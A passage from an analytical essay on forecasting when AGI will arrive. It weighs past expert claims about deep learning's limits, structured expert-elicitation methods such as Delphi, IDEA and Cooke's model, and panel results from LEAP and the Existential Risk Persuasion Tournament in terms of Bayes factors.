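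If experts named 20 barriers in some year and 8 of them lasted nine years, a reader who knows nothing else about a newly claimed barrier can give it a 40% chance of lasting nine years. In the four-premise argument about continual learning, this number would replace the scaling and delay premises, which together imply that the barrier will last. It would not replace the need premise, because a barrier can last without blocking progress.

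The 40% doesn't show whether experts are good at picking barriers. Suppose models lacked 100 abilities, and 40 were still missing nine years later. If experts had named 8 of those 40 and 12 of the other 60, they would have picked 20% of each group, so being named would be no evidence that a barrier would last. If they had named 14 of the 40 and 6 of the 60, they would have picked 35% of the lasting barriers and 10% of the others, a Bayes factor of 3.5 in favour of a named barrier lasting. Nobody can calculate this factor for AI, because nobody kept a list of the missing abilities that experts didn't mention.

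### Forty limitations from 2020

The best list of claims to check comes from Carla Zoe Cremer, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2019 and early 2020, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-3, she interviewed 25 experts in fields including machine learning, cognitive psychology, philosophy, mathematics and neuroscience. She asked what they believed deep learning would never be able to do, and whether they saw limitations that others missed. They compared deep learning with a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the abilities that economically relevant tasks require. She collected 40 limitations in the experts' own terms, so some probably overlap.

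Cremer chose her interviewees for variety and asked them for no probabilities, so the list doesn't show how common each view was or how long anyone expected a limitation to last. She also found five questions on which optimists and pessimists read the same evidence differently:

- whether neural networks form abstract representations
- whether the way they generalise is a reason for optimism
- whether they can, or need to, build causal models of the world
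- whether planning will emerge in complex enough environments
- whether a system has to learn by intervening in a real environment

Optimists expected scale and incremental improvements to overcome most of the limitations, while pessimists thought essential insights were missing. The evidence on planning favors the optimists most, since agents now complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours.

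Cremer and Whittlestone's *Canaries in Technology Mines* gives one-line definitions of 34 limitations from these interviews. Eight of the fairly concrete ones are compared below with the systems of late 2026.

| Limitation | What experts said was missing | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Building and analysing sentences by correct rules | Fell |
| Reading comprehension | Following narrative, themes and characters in long texts | Fell |
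| Mathematical reasoning | Developing proofs and following deductions | Fell |
| Efficient learning | Learning from small amounts of data | Partly fell |
| Theorising | Proposing theories and testable hypotheses | Partly fell |
| Brittle environments | Coping with irregular settings that lack clear rewards and quick feedback | Partly fell |
| Continual learning | Learning continuously as new data arrive | Stands |
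| Interpretability | Letting researchers understand and manipulate a network's workings | Stands |

Any current chatbot can write grammatical sentences and discuss the characters in a novel. AI's abilities have changed the most in mathematics. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of AI agents, working under one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

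The claim that models can't learn efficiently has been only partly refuted. A model can correctly use a new word after a user defines it in a sentence, but it needed far more text to gain this ability than a person reads in a lifetime.

The evidence on theorising is also mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents devised better fixes for measurable faults in small models than 28 experienced researchers had proposed. But in *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two safety research proposals, and the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

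Driverless cars are a fair test of the claim that AI is brittle in real-world environments. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The same month, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure.

Continual learning is still a limitation if it means changing a model's weights after release, but not if saving notes counts as learning. Interpretability has advanced, and researchers can find and adjust some of a model's internal features. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that other methods cannot yet fully replace reading the reasoning that models write out.

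After almost seven years, three of the eight limitations have been overcome, three have been partly overcome and two remain. The tally depends on which eight are chosen. Choosing limitations with concrete definitions probably raised the number overcome, because developers can train directly for abilities they can measure. Conscious perception is also on the list, but it can't be scored because nobody knows how to test for it.

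### Dreyfus and a method for judging old predictions

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in *Alchemy and AI*, which he wrote for RAND in 1965. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) uses Dreyfus's paper as one of five test cases for a method of judging predictions.

Armstrong and colleagues begin by extracting a statement that could turn out false, even from a purely philosophical argument. In 1961 J. R. Lucas argued that AI was impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a true statement that the machine's formal system cannot prove. This inability puts no limit on what a machine could do in practice, so they extract a weaker prediction, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. They warn against picking whichever version is easiest to attack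 or defend.

Then they look for hidden assumptions. Lucas, for example, assumed that a real program instantly proves everything it can prove, which no program or person does. After that, they bring in whatever evidence exists and rely on the expert's judgement only for the questions that remain.

In one analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, made between 1950 and 2012, how far to trust an expert's judgement depends mainly on the task. Experts do well when a task is repetitive, breaks into parts and gives quick feedback, and forecasting AI has almost none of these features. Excluding dates after 2100, the experts' dates had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' dates 27. More than a third of all the predictions put AI's arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. To avoid being swayed by a forecaster's reputation, a reader can imagine that the Archbishop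 of Canterbury or Warren Buffett had made the same prediction, and check whether it is still as convincing.

Dreyfus was right that the optimism of 1965 would fade, that decent chess programs were a long way off, and that computers would struggle with the ambiguity of ordinary language. But he took these points too far, writing that "the boundary may be near" and that intelligent machines would need something other than digital computers. A digital computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and computers struggled with ambiguity in language for about half a century. The barriers he named lasted for decades, so readers who had used them to expect slow progress would have been right, but he did not foresee that researchers would invent methods to overcome them.

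Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a reader applying their method in 1965 would have trusted the organisers of the Dartmouth conference over Dreyfus and been wrong, because most of the signs they look for favoured the organisers. Dreyfus was an outsider to AI, while the organisers included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and people who had designed working computers. The organisers expected a significant advance from one summer's work. The method makes a claim's meaning and assumptions clearer, but it couldn't show who was right in this dispute.

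A commenter on *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong's post about Dreyfus, objected that there was nothing to learn from Dreyfus. The commenter compared him to a classifier that puts every case in the more common of two classes, and so is right 75% of the time if 75% of cases belong to that class. Armstrong replied that Dreyfus had also been right about the reasons. A verdict that a critic would give regardless of the facts is almost no evidence, as with LeCun's opposition to language models. The useful information in *Alchemy and AI* was the particular obstacles it named and its explanations of why they were hard.

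Armstrong and colleagues also separate goals that people can reach with hard work and resources, whose dates are often predictable, from goals that need a new insight. As an example of the second kind, they asked how anyone would predict when the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, would be solved. It was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI. Hardly anyone in 2014 would have guessed that, which fits their view that insights are hard to date. But much of the progress that made such AI possible came from putting more resources into larger training runs. Forecasters who think an ability needs an insight should therefore allow for the possibility that more money and computing power will produce that insight.

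### Marcus's ten challenges

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, listed ten challenges for deep learning and concluded that AGI would also need other techniques. Most of the ten are qualified with "thus far", so later progress can't refute them. But he also wrote that deep learning might be approaching a wall, and he gave examples that anyone can now try on current models.

To illustrate how much data deep learning needs, Marcus defined a "schmister" as a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. He observed that people can use the word at once, while deep learning had no mechanism for learning from a definition. Another example was a reading test in which researchers added one irrelevant sentence to each passage, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus also asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a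 pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to answer such questions with deep learning, but current chatbots answer them easily.

Three of Marcus's ten claims no longer hold by the standard used for Cremer's list: that deep learning had no natural way to handle the nested structure of sentences, that it struggled with open-ended inference, and that it was poorly integrated with prior knowledge. Models acquired that knowledge from text, without anyone having to encode it.

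Models have partly overcome three of the claimed limitations. They still need huge amounts of data to train, but not to learn a new word. They apply skills to many unfamiliar tasks, but researchers still dispute how far they generalise beyond their training data. They can answer everyday questions about cause and effect, though researchers disagree about whether they represent causes or only patterns in what people write about causes.

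The other four claims mostly still hold. Networks remain hard to understand. Models with fixed weights still depend on the world staying fairly stable, although they can look up recent facts. Users can't fully trust the answers. A test of seven chatbots before the American elections of November 2026 found that 14% of their October answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). Engineers still can't guarantee how a model will behave in new circumstances. In October 2026 METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

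The limitation claims that proved wrong were about what a system could do on a given task, while those that still hold are mostly about whether people can understand it, rely on it or update it. How much a limitation should change a forecast therefore depends on the milestone. Unreliable answers, for example, are a stronger reason to expect slow adoption than to doubt that AI will match professionals on tests by 2035.

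Marcus may have been right that deep learning needed to be combined with other tools, since today's systems use calculators, search engines and software that checks proofs. But this gives little support for a later timeline, because developers added those tools within a few years. His argument therefore fails at the delay premise of the four-premise argument, even though the need premise held.

### What the tallies leave out

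Limitation claims that turn out wrong get more attention than those that hold up. In 2022 LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. GPT-4 answered the question correctly within about a year, and his remark became a standard example of a failed prediction. Models still can't learn lastingly after release, but nobody publishes an article each year to point that out. Checking every item on a list written in advance, such as Cremer's, avoids the bias that comes from collecting famous failures.

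Critics also shift their emphasis after a claim fails, which makes it hard to say what has been refuted. In 2018 Marcus complained that no deep learning system could draw open-ended inferences with anything like human accuracy. His later Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, included examples of a chatbot that claimed Bill Gates had invented COVID-19 and a system that made up expert opinions about eating socks. Marcus had already listed untrustworthy answers in 2018, so this objection was not new. But if readers treat "deep learning is hitting a wall" as one claim, whether they consider it refuted will depend on which year's examples they have in mind.

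Experts stop citing a limitation once AI overcomes it, so the limitations they cite in 2026 include several that have already withstood years of well-funded effort. Continual learning, for instance, was already an old problem when Cremer's experts named it. The share of her list that has been overcome therefore probably overstates the chance that these older limitations will be overcome soon. That share is a better guide for a newly named limitation.

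### Whether past refutations predict the next

*Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* (2022), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the failure of past limitation claims is not a good reason to dismiss new ones. Neural network researchers spent decades hearing what the method could not do, and then proved the sceptics wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor say these researchers now tend to dismiss new sceptics too, even when the problem is of a different kind. Recognising an object in a picture is a problem of perception, and success at it is little evidence that AI can predict whether someone will commit a crime or do well in a job.

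They also think that deep learning, which once faced technical obstacles such as too little data and computing power, now faces obstacles involving people and institutions as well. Researchers are used to declaring a problem solved when a system does well on a benchmark, but a single failure in medicine or driving can be catastrophic, and products often take another five or ten years after a successful prototype.

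The opposing argument is that people who bet against deep learning have often been wrong. In 2019, GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, and critics said it lacked reasoning, common sense and a grasp of the physical world. Models overcame much of that within a few years. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on a set of doctorate-level science questions, but by the end of 2024 OpenAI's models were outscoring people with doctorates in the relevant fields. Todd's finding that most recent forecasts underestimated AI progress also supports this argument.

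Driverless cars provide evidence for both sides. Waymo's ridership now counts against Narayanan and Kapoor, who in 2022 listed driverless cars among the things people were still waiting for. But the freeway ban supports their warning about rare situations that nobody anticipated during development.

Their strongest point is that refuting a limitation claim is evidence only about similar problems. But they described the natural language tasks in which deep learning had succeeded as highly circumscribed, like chess, and one reader objected that language as a whole is nothing like that. If she is right, the successes cover a much wider range of problems than they allowed, and are better evidence for judging the next claim about an ability.

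Their best examples of lasting limits are also weaker evidence about AGI than they seem. If crime and job performance are hard to predict because the future is uncertain, people can't predict them well either, and a machine can match people without predicting them any better.

### A rough Bayes factor for a new claim

A forecaster can repeat the continual-learning calculation by multiplying the probability that the barrier lasts until 2035 by the probability that AGI requires overcoming it. The table does this for three kinds of claim, starting from a 30% forecast that did not account for the barrier.

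| Claim | Barrier lasts to 2035 | AGI needs it | New forecast | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newly named gap that a benchmark can measure | 25% | 20% | 28.5% | 0.93 |
| A typical claim | 45% | 35% | 25.3% | 0.79 |
| A problem that has resisted researchers for decades | 80% | 50% | 18.0% | 0.51 |

The 25% is the share of the eight limitations on Cremer's list that clearly still stand. The 45% also counts each limitation that has partly fallen as half, which gives 3.5 out of 8, or 44%. The 80% applies Lindy's law to catastrophic forgetting, a problem about 35 years old, which gives it a 35/(35 + 9), or 80%, chance of lasting another 9 years. Few people worked on the problem for most of those 35 years, so 80% may be too high.

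The chances that AGI needs the missing ability are guesses. We can't estimate them from past claims, because nobody has built AGI and seen which abilities it can do without. Models have become much more capable despite the limitations that remain, which is some reason to keep these guesses low.

So for someone who starts at 30%, a new limitation claim from a credible expert justifies a factor between about 0.5 and 0.95, and usually around 0.8. Most forecasters have already heard that AI lacks important abilities, which moves the factor closer to 1. If the 30% already included half the chance of a block, the factor would be 0.88 for the typical claim and 0.68 for the strongest one. With a prior of 60% that didn't already include any chance of a block, the same judgements give factors from 0.88 down to 0.38, because a block then removes more probability.

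These factors apply when a reader knows only that an expert made the claim. A reader who has checked the argument and found it unusually good can use a lower one, but a factor of 1/10 would require an 86% chance that the barrier blocks AGI until 2035. All three rows assume a milestone that leaves out physical work, like the Forecasting Research Institute's. The chances in the third column should be higher if the milestone is machines that do every task, including physical ones.

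## Structured elicitation from expert panels

The weakest numbers in that last table are one person's guesses about whether AGI needs a missing ability. A forecaster could average the answers of several experts instead, which usually cancels some of their individual errors. But experts who talk freely tend to follow whoever speaks first or has the highest rank, and experts who never talk may interpret the question differently without noticing. Structured elicitation is a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from experts and combining them, designed to avoid both problems.

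### Four protocols

Delphi, the oldest of these procedures, came out of RAND in the 1950s. A facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and each answers alone. The facilitator then circulates a summary, usually the median and the range covering the middle half of the answers, along with the reasons given by people at the extremes. Answers are anonymous. The experts can then revise their answers, and the cycle repeats for perhaps two to four rounds. The final median is the panel's forecast. In the first experiment, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds, the highest was about twice the lowest.

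A panel can agree and still be wrong. In 1964 a RAND Delphi panel gave a median date of about 1990 for a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, which was more than thirty years too early. Delphi panels have done better in experiments. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed these in 1999 and found that Delphi panels were more accurate than a plain average of people's first answers in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary meetings, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of the experiments used students answering general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence of how well experts forecast something that has never happened.

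In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts answer privately before they talk to one another. Each researches the question alone, then gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and, for quantities, their confidence that the truth lies in the range. Asking for the extremes first is meant to keep people from fixing on one number. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator, who pushes them to explain differences and clear up ambiguous wording, but not to agree. Each gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these. In an Australian test, Victoria Hemming and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups to forecast 14 events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and discussion improved both, partly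 because people discovered that they had read a question differently.

The Sheffield framework asks experts to agree on a single probability curve for an unknown quantity. They read a shared dossier of evidence, and each privately gives a median and quartiles. The facilitator draws everyone's curves on one chart and, after a discussion, asks the group what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing all of it. The agreed curve may therefore not match any member's own view. An expert can accept that an observer would give some weight to a colleague's argument without changing her own mind. Researchers have published few tests of whether the agreed curve is more accurate than an average of the individual curves, partly because people tend to use the framework for quantities that nobody measures afterwards.

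Roger Cooke's method, often called the classical model, tests each expert by asking her, alongside the questions of interest, about ten questions from the same field whose answers the researchers know but she does not. For each question, she gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. If her ranges are well calibrated, the truth should fall outside them about one time in ten. Her calibration score is the probability that a mismatch at least as large as hers would arise by chance if her ranges were right. Her weight is based on this score multiplied by another for how narrow her ranges are, and experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

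The weights can be very unequal. Suppose one expert's ranges miss the truth on one of ten test questions and another's miss it on five, twice on the low side and three times on the high side. Their calibration scores are about 0.68 and 0.014, so if their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 50 times the weight of the second. Abigail Colson and Cooke checked 33 professional studies by setting the weights from some of the test questions and scoring the panel on the rest. The weighted panel beat an equal-weighted one in 26 of them. Robert Clemen had found no clear advantage in a smaller, earlier set of studies, but Colson and Cooke's result is still the best evidence for any of the four methods on questions in experts' own fields.

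For AI timelines, it is hard to find test questions that are informative about AGI. Benchmark forecasts are the obvious candidates because they resolve within a year or two. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. So if scores come in high, Cooke's weights would move a panel's timeline earlier. But a person can have a long timeline because she thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards AGI. Epoch AI names this as a central difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades. Someone like Erdil could forecast every benchmark correctly and keep his long timeline, so the weights would not show which of the two has the better timeline.

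### How wording changes the answer

All four protocols combine answers that depend on how each person understood the question. Grace and colleagues tested for this in their 2023 survey, published in a journal in 2025, by asking for the same forecast in two ways. They asked some respondents how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task within 10, 20 and 40 years, and others how many years it would take for that chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

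Survey respondents give different timelines depending on whether they are asked for the year that matches a given probability or the probability by a given year. Someone with a settled timeline should describe the same curve either way. In the 2016 version of the survey, respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of reaching the milestone gave a median answer of 40 years, while those asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts answers by 10 to 15 years within a single definition of the milestone. The 2047 median combines both kinds of answer, so it describes neither group.

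The gap between 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation is much larger, perhaps partly because of the order of the questions. Before estimating when all labour would be automated, respondents dated the automation of particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then of a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all of them. Adamczewski recommends pooling the answers to the two questions and reporting a range, with a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting either median, but it treats disagreement between two wordings as uncertainty about AI.

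Such surveys are better used to track how answers to the same question change over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Some of that change could reflect who answered, because the 2023 survey recruited from six publication venues and the 2022 survey from only two.

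### A scaling question without a date

In a survey for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. This result can't be turned into a date, though writers often cite it as evidence that AGI is far away.

The question did not include a year or numerical probabilities. One respondent's "unlikely" may mean 40% and another's 5%, and 76% is the share of respondents who chose those words, not the probability that scaling will fail. It is also unclear what counts as a current approach, since developers have added new kinds of training every couple of years.

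Even a perfect answer to the survey question would give a forecaster only one of the numbers she needs for the mixture of two timelines, which is s, the probability that present methods are enough. Suppose she reads the survey as s = 0.2 and keeps a 50% chance of AGI within five years if they are. Her overall five-year forecast is 39% if the alternative is that one idea as big as the transformer is missing, and 19% if it is that two are missing in sequence. Respondents who expected a replacement for deep learning in 2028 and respondents who expected one in 2090 would have ticked the same box. A follow-up question asking when AGI would arrive if scaling failed would have been much more informative.

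### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to repeatedly ask the same people questions whose answers can be scored. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts made up of highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies, and policy researchers. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts, and members of the public answer the same monthly surveys. For most quantities, each person gives a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile, and explains their reasoning in writing. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

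Recording each person's range as well as a best guess lets researchers separate individual uncertainty from disagreement between experts, both of which a median hides. Across the questions where panellists could express uncertainty, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation in expert forecasts and disagreement for 51%. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, but a quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

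The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, produced the AGI forecast described earlier, with a median probability of 80% that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Panellists were forecasting whether more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. This question can be scored, but a panellist who expects AGI in 2045 and then a decade of argument over whether it counts should answer 2055. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is also slightly inconsistent, since its article sets the bar at the 90th-percentile professional in the main text but refers to the top human performance in a footnote.

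In the same wave, the panel repeated a question from its first survey for the first time. Panelists forecast AI's impact on society by 2040, not the date of AGI, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because these are the same people, a change in who answered can't explain the rise. Individually, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than that and 11% fell by more than that. The small change in the average therefore includes a fair number of large updates in opposite directions.

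The wave also asked what would enable or block AGI by 2040, but the Institute's published highlights leave out the answers. An earlier exercise came closer to testing claims about AI's limitations. One of the panel's researchers explains in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* that they first asked people to list AI's cognitive limitations in their own words, then turned the most common answers into a forecasting question for the next survey. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts forecast which of these limitations panellists would still regard as serious in 2030. Their forecasts are evidence about how long a limitation will last, which the four-premise argument needs, but not about whether AGI requires overcoming it.

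LEAP's early forecasts have mostly been too slow. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. Todd reports that it reached 94% by September 2026, when AI also seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem. In a separate survey of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the forecast for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. Other forecasts were more accurate, and Epoch AI found that the median forecasts in a different survey were mostly close to what happened in 2025. A forecaster using LEAP's 2050 median should probably move it earlier, but the benchmark errors don't show by how many years.

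### What 23% meant

The first LEAP survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all freelance software engineers and compresses years of research into days or months. The paper as released in November 2025 reports that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario. But the survey had asked panellists to estimate what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match.

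The share of votes a panellist expects an outcome to receive is different from her probability of that outcome. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and thinks 85% of the panel would recognise it if it happened and 10% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. She should expect "rapid" to get 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 10% = 25% of the votes. Another panellist may be certain that progress will be middling, and so give rapid progress zero probability, but still answer 25% because he expects a quarter of the panel to mistake middling progress for rapid.

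Readers outside the Institute spotted the problem, and the researchers corrected the paper to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction fixed the description but couldn't recover the probabilities. At least one panellist has said he misread the question, and others probably did too, so the 23% mixes answers to different questions.

The researchers used the awkward wording because a forecast of "rapid progress" can't be scored unless someone decides in 2030 whether it happened, and a panel's vote does that. They could have kept the forecast both scorable and meaningful by asking for each respondent's own probability as well as the predicted vote. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used similar scenarios and asked each respondent directly for the probability of each one. Economists gave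 moderate or rapid progress an average probability of 61.4%. Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen to the economy in each scenario. They found that the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from the effects they expected from very capable AI, and less from how soon they expected it.

### Whether arguments move forecasts

The Delphi and IDEA methods rely on people improving their estimates when they hear one another's reasons. The largest test of this idea on AI concerned extinction risk rather than timelines. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants forecast alone, then debated in teams and revised their forecasts. They were rewarded for accuracy and for persuasive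 explanations.

After months of debate, the superforecasters and AI experts had hardly converged. The median superforecaster ended with a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert with 3%. The experts' odds were about eight times the superforecasters', so everything the experts said would have needed a combined Bayes factor of about 8 to bring a typical superforecaster up to their figure.

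The forecasts may have moved so little for several reasons. Each side had grounds to discount the other, since people who study AI risk for a living disproportionately feared it beforehand, and many superforecasters knew little about the technology. A forecast of extinction by 2100 also depends on a chain of beliefs, so an argument that changes one of them changes the forecast much less. Nobody will be able to check the answer for decades, and the organisers had to reward such forecasts partly by how well people predicted the views of others. Participants also had dozens of questions to answer. However, a later adversarial collaboration gave people weeks on AI risk alone and their forecasts still changed little, which is evidence against lack of time as the explanation.

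Small updates were right if both groups had already heard the main arguments, or had judged correctly that an eloquent case for AI risk was likely to exist whether or not the risk was high. So a failure to converge doesn't show that the arguments were bad or the listeners stubborn.

The questions that have since resolved give a better idea of who should have changed their forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute's analysis of 38 such questions, finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. On AI, both were too cautious, the superforecasters more so. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to what happened. The last column divides one group's probability by the other's.

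| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is a Bayes factor for the experts' view of AI progress against the superforecasters'. Multiplying them gives about 65, but all four outcomes reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. The true factor is probably much closer to the ratio in a single row. This evidence favours the experts only on the speed of AI progress, so the superforecasters could still be right about extinction.

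On the tournament's timelines question, the median superforecaster gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. Four years later, LEAP's superforecasters gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it arrives by then. This implies about a 40% chance by 2047, and so a Bayes factor of at least 2.5 in favour of AGI by 2050. The comparison is loose because the people, definitions and judges differ, but superforecasters seem to have updated much more over four years of watching AI improve than during the tournament's four months of argument.

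### Asking a panel for a Bayes factor

None of these panels asked for a Bayes factor, but their protocols would need little change to do so. The organisers would define the milestone and precisely describe one piece of evidence, such as "the best public model in 2028 fails a month-long test of learning on the job", preferably before anyone knew the result. Each panellist would then answer two questions in private. Out of 100 futures in which AGI arrives by 2035, in how many do models fail this test? Out of 100 futures in which it doesn't, how many? The facilitator would divide each panellist's first answer by their second to get a Bayes factor, show everyone the spread, ask the people at each end to explain their reasoning, and collect a second round of answers, as in IDEA.

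The ordinary average of the panellists' factors depends on which hypothesis the organisers put on top of the fraction. Suppose five panellists end up with factors of 1/10, 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 1, which average 0.61. With "no AGI by 2035" on top, the same judgements would be 10, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1. These average 3.15, which is 0.32 when inverted. The geometric mean averages the evidence in bits, so its result is equivalent to 0.48 whichever hypothesis is on top. That would lower a 30% forecast to 17%, while the median factor, 2/3, would lower it only to 22%. The panellist who answered 1/10 accounts for a good part of this difference, so the facilitator should spend most of the discussion on that answer.

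Pooling Bayes factors also keeps disagreements about priors out of the result, but people are often bad at estimating them. In experiments from the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards described two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue, and drew twelve chips from one of them, getting eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that it was the mainly red bag at 70% to 80%, which implies a Bayes factor of around 2 to 4. The actual factor is about 30, and the right answer is 97%. Edwards concluded that people judge single pieces of evidence tolerably well but combine them badly. He designed a system in which people estimated a likelihood ratio for each item and a computer multiplied them. In simulations, it produced firmer conclusions than unaided people did from the same evidence.

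People can also update too much on evidence. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky showed in 1992 that people respond too much to how striking evidence is and too little to how much of it there is, so they would overrate a single spectacular demonstration or absurd mistake by a new AI model. In a 1979 study by Michael Doherty and colleagues, people had to work out which of two islands a pot had come from, and many looked up how common its features were on one island without checking the other. An expert who says that models would certainly fail a test if AGI were far away makes the same mistake unless they also estimate how likely models would be to fail it if AGI were close. Asking for both probabilities prevents this mistake, though the estimates may still be poor.

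Practice at updating may help. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that in a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, the people who updated often and in small steps were the most accurate. Those forecasters learned the outcomes within months, but nobody gets feedback like that on a Bayes factor for AGI by 2035.

A panel could be tested on questions that resolve sooner instead. The organisers might ask half its members for a probability before and after each piece of news about AI, and the other half for the two likelihoods, then combine the second group's factors with their starting forecasts. Comparing the two halves' accuracy once the questions resolved would show whether asking for factors helps. In a small, related pilot, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much they expected AI progress to speed up, given various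 hypothetical results on tests of AI's ability to do AI research. An analyst can work out the factors implied by such answers, as with Greenblatt's published forecasts. For example, a panellist who goes from 20% to 35% on learning of a result has implicitly given it a factor of about 2.2.

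## Conditional trees and the value of a question

Before the evidence arrives, a forecaster can decide how much a claim about AI's limitations should change her AGI timeline. She turns the claim into a question that will have an answer within a few years, then writes down her AGI forecast for each possible answer. Most research on this method has used it to forecast extinction caused by AI, so the results are more useful for judging the method than for estimating when AGI will arrive.

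### From a claim to a question

Suppose an essay argues that models can't learn from experience in a lasting way, and that AGI requires this ability. "Will AI solve continual learning?" is a poor question because people could argue about the answer for years. A usable question has a deadline, a threshold and someone to judge it, such as "By the end of 2028, will an independent evaluator report that a public AI system, after a month of work on one company's software, completes at least 20% more new tasks there than a fresh copy of itself?"

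The forecaster then gives four numbers. She puts AGI by 2035 at 30% and the chance of a yes at 40%. If the answer is yes, her forecast for AGI will be 48%, and if it is no, 18%. As with any test, the two branches must average back to her present forecast:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C)

Here U is the main event, AGI by 2035, and C is a yes to the crux, the question whose answer would change her forecast. Her numbers pass the check, since 0.4 × 48% + 0.6 × 18% = 30%. A forecast of 80% after a yes would fail it, because the chance of both a yes and AGI by 2035 would then be 32%, more than the 30% she gives AGI by 2035 overall. If she keeps 40% for a yes and 30% for AGI by 2035, her forecast after a yes can't exceed 75%.

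The implied Bayes factors are 2.2 for a yes and 0.5 for a no, so she expects a yes with 64% probability if AGI is coming by 2035 and 30% if it isn't. She never had to estimate those likelihoods directly.

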